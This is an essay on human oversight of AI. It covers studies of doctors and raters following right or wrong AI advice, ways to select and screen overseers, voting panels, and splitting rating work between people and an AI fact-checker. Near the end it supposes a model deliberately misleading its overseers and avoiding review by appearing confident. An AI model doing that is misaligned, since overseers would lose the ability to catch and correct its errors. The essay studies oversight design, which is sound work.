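By this calculation, when a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI, the AI is right 43% of the time if its accuracy is 75%, 59% if it is 85% and 83% if it is 95%. The doctor should usually keep their own answer when the AI's accuracy is 75% and accept the AI's answer when it is 95%, unless something about the case suggests otherwise. A doctor's habit of trusting their own judgement can therefore be sensible for years and become harmful as AI improves.

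In the Barrett's study, the AI was right in 76% of its disagreements with experts and 78% of those with non-experts, so on average the experts had almost as much reason to defer to it as the non-experts did.

Knowledge relevant to the particular case helps a doctor tell good advice from bad. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) removed that knowledge by inventing a disease and a drug. An AI labelled 60 fictional patients as highly or barely sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

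The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. Members of the public had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment. Despite their general medical training, the doctors did not discover that the labels were wrong.

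The AI's labels also distorted the evidence the doctors saw, because more of the patients labelled highly sensitive received the drug. At those treatment rates, about 65% of them would recover, compared with 48% of the other patients. To avoid being misled, doctors had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people much better at resisting an unhelpful adviser, but that feedback told them directly who had been right.

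### Wrong diagnoses with written reasoning

Some recent studies gave doctors a language model's reasoning or sources along with its answer, which is closer to persuasion. None of these models was instructed to persuade the doctor, and all are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

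| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (p = 0.001). They followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw little or no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made its mistakes more convincing. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern among high-school graduates, who accepted more right answers but not more wrong ones when they saw a model's full reasoning.

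The list of five diagnoses was much more misleading. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it seemed complete to radiologists, so they stopped looking for other possibilities. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier to spot. The step-by-step format contained only four wrong diagnoses.

The formats had broadly similar effects on radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and those with more. Specialists working on cases in their own field also did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. These comparisons are of overall accuracy, so they don't show whether experience helped radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis.

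Evidence that looks relevant can mislead specialists even when it doesn't support the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. Each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported it, and answered again.

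Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and doctors at every level of experience improved. When the model was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted its answer 64% of the time. When the model was wrong and the doctor right, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. These doctors therefore showed some discernment, but their opinion of the sources made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Corrected a wrong answer when AI was right | Gave up a right answer when AI was wrong |
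|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supported the AI | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but many were probably about the right disease or drug without establishing the point in question. Genuine quotations helped novices reach the truth in the story debates, but there an opponent could answer a misleading quotation by quoting a different passage, and these doctors had no opponent to do that.

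The numbers for wrong advice are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for a different one. The study also doesn't report whether senior doctors resisted wrong answers better than junior ones.

Training in how to use AI did not prevent such errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Half of the trial used error-free suggestions, and the other half used suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes.

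The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given error-free AI suggestions had an average diagnostic score of 84.9%, while those given suggestions with planted errors scored 14 points lower. The second group's leading diagnosis was also correct 18.3 points less often. Because both groups received AI advice, the comparison doesn't show how much worse the bad advice made doctors than they would have been unaided. The averages also include doctors who never consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

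The most direct comparison of novices with experts is Xu and colleagues' August 2026 study of skin diagnosis by lay people and clinicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay people who received AI explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The benefit of expertise may have been easier to detect because lay people and experienced physicians differ in knowledge far more than junior and senior radiologists do.

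## Choosing and preparing overseers

Experience protected doctors from wrong AI advice in some experiments but did little in others, so developers can't rely on seniority alone when choosing overseers. They have to decide whom to recruit for which questions, and they need a way to check whether those people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

### From superforecasters to superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell modelled their "superjudges" on superforecasters, people unusually good at predicting world events. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded a forecasting competition among five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, which included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won four years running with forecasts from volunteers. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy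 and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project put its most accurate 2% into elite teams each year. These superforecasters stayed accurate for years, whereas people who had just been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

The evidence that amateur forecasters beat experts is weak. One popular claim is that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the evidence and explains that 30% is the margin by which the project's best method of combining forecasts beat a prediction market in which analysts bet on events. The combined forecasts came from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Only one study in the review compared a crowd of forecasters with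 a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

A later tournament had a similar result. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about pandemics, nuclear weapons, AI and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved so far, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The specialists were less wrong about AI, giving the eventual outcomes on four benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters.

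General skill therefore seems to add to subject knowledge more than replace it. Even among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, those who knew more about politics were more accurate, as were those who reasoned well with numbers and were more open-minded.

It isn't clear that judging AI arguments is a stable skill like forecasting. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Skill at detecting lies seems much less stable. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* cites an analysis of 12,704 people who judged whether others were lying. The estimated reliability of individual differences in ability was 0.13, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent differences. People who did well with one set of speakers would therefore have little reason to expect the same with the next.

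Judging a debate may be more like forecasting, since the judge has evidence to weigh, while deciding whether to believe a lone adviser may be more like lie detection. The two best judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right every time, but all their debates were about stories. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from experience, but each of their judges gave only one verdict. Finding superjudges would require comparing the same judges' scores across several subjects, which neither group did.

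### What to select for

A degree or job title is easy to verify and gives some idea of how often a person will already know the answer. It is a weaker guide to how that person will respond to bad advice. In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, experts abandoned correct answers about as often as non-experts when the AI was wrong.

Asking people how much they know is even easier, but current evidence suggests it is almost useless for choosing overseers. Mystery enthusiasts were no better than others at judging debates about mysteries, and people who rated their own expertise highly were no harder for an AI adviser to persuade.

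Developers could also question prospective judges, as lawyers question prospective jurors to exclude those who have already made up their minds. For judges of AI arguments, it makes more sense to exclude people with something to lose, such as a scientist whose reputation depends on one of the answers, than people with strong views. Developers could easily identify strong views by asking candidates for their answer and confidence beforehand, but the unsure participants studied by Jones and colleagues followed an AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Selecting for open minds would therefore produce judges who are easy to move in either direction. Developers can also hide which answer the AI under test prefers, so that judges can't simply side with or against it.

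The remaining option is to measure how people judge. Mellers and colleagues report that forecasters whose predictions were closest to the group's combined forecast were among the most accurate, so organisers could pick them out before anyone knew the answers. Choosing overseers this way would be risky with a persuasive AI, because if it misled most of the judges, those closest to the majority would be the ones it had misled. A test for overseers therefore needs questions with known answers.

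### A screening test with planted arguments

The test could work like this:

1. Specialists write questions with two possible answers and agree on which is right. They include some questions that most candidates will get wrong.
2. The candidate answers each question alone and says how confident they are.
3. An AI argues for one of the answers. The examiner chooses which one at random, so the AI is right half the time whatever the candidate thinks. The candidate knows that the AI may be wrong but not how often.
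4. The candidate answers again. They get no feedback until the end, because it would teach them how far to trust this AI instead of testing how they judge its arguments.
5. The examiner looks at the questions on which the AI disagreed with the candidate. They count right answers given up and wrong answers corrected, and report the two rates separately.
6. Some weeks later, the candidate takes a second version on another subject, to show whether the result was luck and whether the skill carries over.

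The table shows invented results for two candidates who each answer 160 questions. Neither changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 120 of 160 (75%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Harmful updates after a wrong argument | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Beneficial updates after a right argument | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Right at the end | 116 of 160 (73%) | 108 of 160 (68%) |

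B could tell good arguments from bad ones. A changed answers equally often for both, and finished ahead only because A knew more at the start. An examiner who used only false arguments, or looked only at the final score, would still choose A.

Suppose both then face harder questions on which they start at 50%, with an AI that is still right half the time. In a quarter of cases the AI will argue against a right answer, and in another quarter it will argue against a wrong one. If A and B are persuaded at the same rates as before, A will remain at 50%, while B will reach 50 + (25 × 0.75) − (25 × 0.25) = 62.5%. B is therefore the better overseer for questions neither of them knows, although A is better for questions A mostly knows.

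These rates are rough even after 160 questions. Knowledgeable candidates make few mistakes for the AI to correct, so A's rate is based on only 20 mistakes. Two corrections out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. At five minutes a question, the test would also take more than 13 hours.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a shortened test of forecasting skill that takes one hour and explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. However, an organisation that accepted only people scoring above the 75th percentile would have rejected a third of known superforecasters.

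A test in which half the arguments are false also doesn't measure how well overseers catch rare errors. AISI points out that almost all the work a human auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Developers could check whether overseers are still catching errors by adding known ones to ordinary work. They would also need to retest overseers on any model trained on those overseers' approval, since training can teach a model which mistakes they miss.

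### Questions that need a specialist

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) shows how far skilled people can fall short outside their own field. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options each. Other specialists in the same subject answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

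The question writers earned bonuses when specialists were right and outsiders were wrong, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions in these subjects. AI models have since overtaken both groups. Nobody argued with the participants, so the results measure how much people know before hearing an AI, not how well they resist one. The results also show that intelligence, time and a search engine can be poor substitutes for training.

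Judges need domain knowledge when an AI's opponent can't reduce the dispute to something a layperson can check, or when only a trained person can see the deciding fact, such as a shadow on a mammogram. Without that knowledge, even a judge with excellent reasoning would have nothing reliable to reason from.

Even a panel of only laypeople depends on specialists, because a specialist has to decide which answers on the screening test are right. If the specialist is wrong, candidates who make the same mistake will score higher.

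### Specialist and lay raters in practice

In Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), hundreds of online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. Google DeepMind had screened these workers for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. A separate group trained in fact-checking supplied the correct answers, with three people rating each sentence. They were experts in the task but not necessarily in the subject of each sentence. Another group completed a long tutorial and then wrote example fact-checks, which the researchers used to train an AI fact-checker.

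*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared lay and specialist ratings more directly, using a collection of paired AI answers. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had rated each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

The comparisons had no answer key, so they can't show whether the experts were right. Across the whole collection, the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so another pair might have produced quite different labels. With only two people in each group, some of the difference between groups must also be due to chance.

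Crowd workers and experts ranked the six AI models in the same order, so a company choosing among those models could have saved money by hiring only crowd workers. But Jha estimates that the choice of group would change at least one model's position in 86% of comparisons of ten models. The choice may matter more in training, where a reward model learns from individual labels, though Jha did not test this. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, so using AI judges in place of people might not reproduce expert opinion.

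Adding specialists does not always produce a clearer answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental health experts who disagreed about the safety of AI responses because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores could not reconcile these differences. A developer who recruits clinicians from only one school of thought may get consistent ratings without noticing that other clinicians would reject them.

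### Panels of judges

Asking several people the same question can make up for individual weakness, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The table includes a panel of nine, calculated the same way.

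| Each judge is right | Three judges, majority right | Nine judges, majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 62% of the time | 68% | 77% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 38% |

Taking a majority vote raises accuracy when the judges are good and lowers it when they are bad, as Carro and colleagues found when they simulated votes among people with right and wrong beliefs. But if judges who are each right 62% of the time always make the same errors, a panel of any size will also be right only 62% of the time.

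Judges on real panels share some errors, so a majority vote improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. In the Google DeepMind project, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six people per sentence raised this to 80.6%. Five independent judges with the same average accuracy would have reached about 90%. Some sentences were probably difficult for everyone. A persuasive AI could make shared errors more common, because every judge would hear the same misleading argument. Giving each judge a separately written debate might reduce these errors.

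Adding novices' votes to an expert's can make the decision worse. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, two novices are each right 60% of the time, and all three judge independently. If each has one vote, the majority is right only 74% of the time, so the expert does better alone. Two equally accurate novices would improve on this expert only if each were right more than two-thirds of the time.

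Weighted votes avoid this problem. The expert's verdict multiplies the odds on an answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each novice's verdict multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Three novices who agree multiply the odds by about 3.4, too little to overrule the expert, but four multiply them by about 5.1, which is enough. These weights are right only if the judges' errors are independent and somebody has measured their accuracy.

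Mixed panels of novices and experts are more attractive when the experts are likely to share a mistake. Three experts who learned the same false belief may be little better than one, while novices might notice that nobody answered a point the AI's opponent raised. A developer could treat the novices' disagreement as a reason for the experts to look again, instead of counting everyone's votes equally.

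Discussion may help in some settings. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to online teams of about 10 to 15, and in all four years these forecasters were more accurate than those who worked alone. Team members had time to share news and reasons. The novices in the science debates had all read the same transcript, and they gained nothing measurable from a few minutes of discussion.

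### Training, practice and pay

The Good Judgment Project also trained some of its forecasters with short online lessons. The lessons taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several sources, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Each year, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones.

The researchers attributed more than half of the combined gains from training, teamwork and selection to a reduction in noise, or random inconsistency, although they had expected training to work by reducing bias. A checklist might also reduce noise among overseers, by making them apply the same standards to every argument. It could cover whether each side answered the other's main point, and which claim the judge had personally checked. Liu and colleagues mention checklists and explicit decision criteria among the proposed remedies for biased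 judgement, but did not test them.

Practice may help more. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers later in the project, the workers' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers attribute this to practice, but they had no unpractised group for comparison, and weaker workers may have dropped out. Feedback changes how much people trust a particular adviser, so practice sessions should probably use several advisers with different track records. Otherwise people may learn which advisers to believe without getting better at judging what advisers say.

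Some workers were offered double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The offer did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and it did not stop them from following the AI fact-checker when it was wrong.

### Dividing the work with an AI

The Google DeepMind team proposed giving each question to whichever rater, human or AI, is likely to be more reliable on it. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. When confidence was above 62%, the researchers accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of the human raters.

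The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, a much higher share than people got right. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Having people judge those sentences instead raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold for low confidence using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

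They then tested different kinds of AI help on the 280 difficult sentences. In the table, the 45% is inferred from the published averages.

| What raters saw | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | 45% | 70% |

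Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when it was right and worst when it was wrong. A member of the research team explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that an average improvement can hide this kind of harm. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With that help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%, though some of the raters had practised in earlier rounds. A one-round debate, in which raters saw a case for each verdict, worked no better than giving them no help. The two reports were long, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

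Once the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the AI's full report with its confidence score made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing both the raters and the help they receive. The AI and its sentences also date from 2023 and 2024, so people might outperform a current model on fewer questions.

Another weakness of dividing work by confidence, as a safety measure, is that no person would see the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The published figures imply that it made about 125 mistakes among the sentences it rated confidently, compared with about 110 among those it passed to people. Developers could also send human raters a random sample of the confident verdicts. This matters most if a model might deliberately mislead its overseers, because it could avoid review by appearing confident.

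### Who should judge questions of value

The case for laypeople is stronger when overseers are asked about what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. In an online discussion of the work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues restated this, saying that humans are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to obtain. An ethicist may know more than a nurse about theories of privacy but has no special knowledge of how much privacy the nurse wants. On this view, a broad lay panel supplies information about people's preferences that specialists can't.

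A commenter objected that people's answers depend on context and on how someone frames the question, and that people sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. The commenter thought a capable AI could predict what a human committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the AI had learned their values correctly. But if framing changes people's answers, an AI that chooses the framing can also influence that check.

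Facts and values are also hard to separate. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury was medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that prevents one stroke in every 100 patients but causes serious bleeding in two. Specialists can better check those numbers, while patients have a strong claim to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. If the AI tells a lay panel that the drug rarely causes bleeding, the panel may approve it even though its values haven't changed.

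A developer could have specialists establish the facts first and then ask laypeople to choose. This works only if the laypeople get the specialists' figures without the AI selecting which ones to mention. It also fails when specialists' values shape their account of the facts, as may happen when mental health experts disagree about what good care is.
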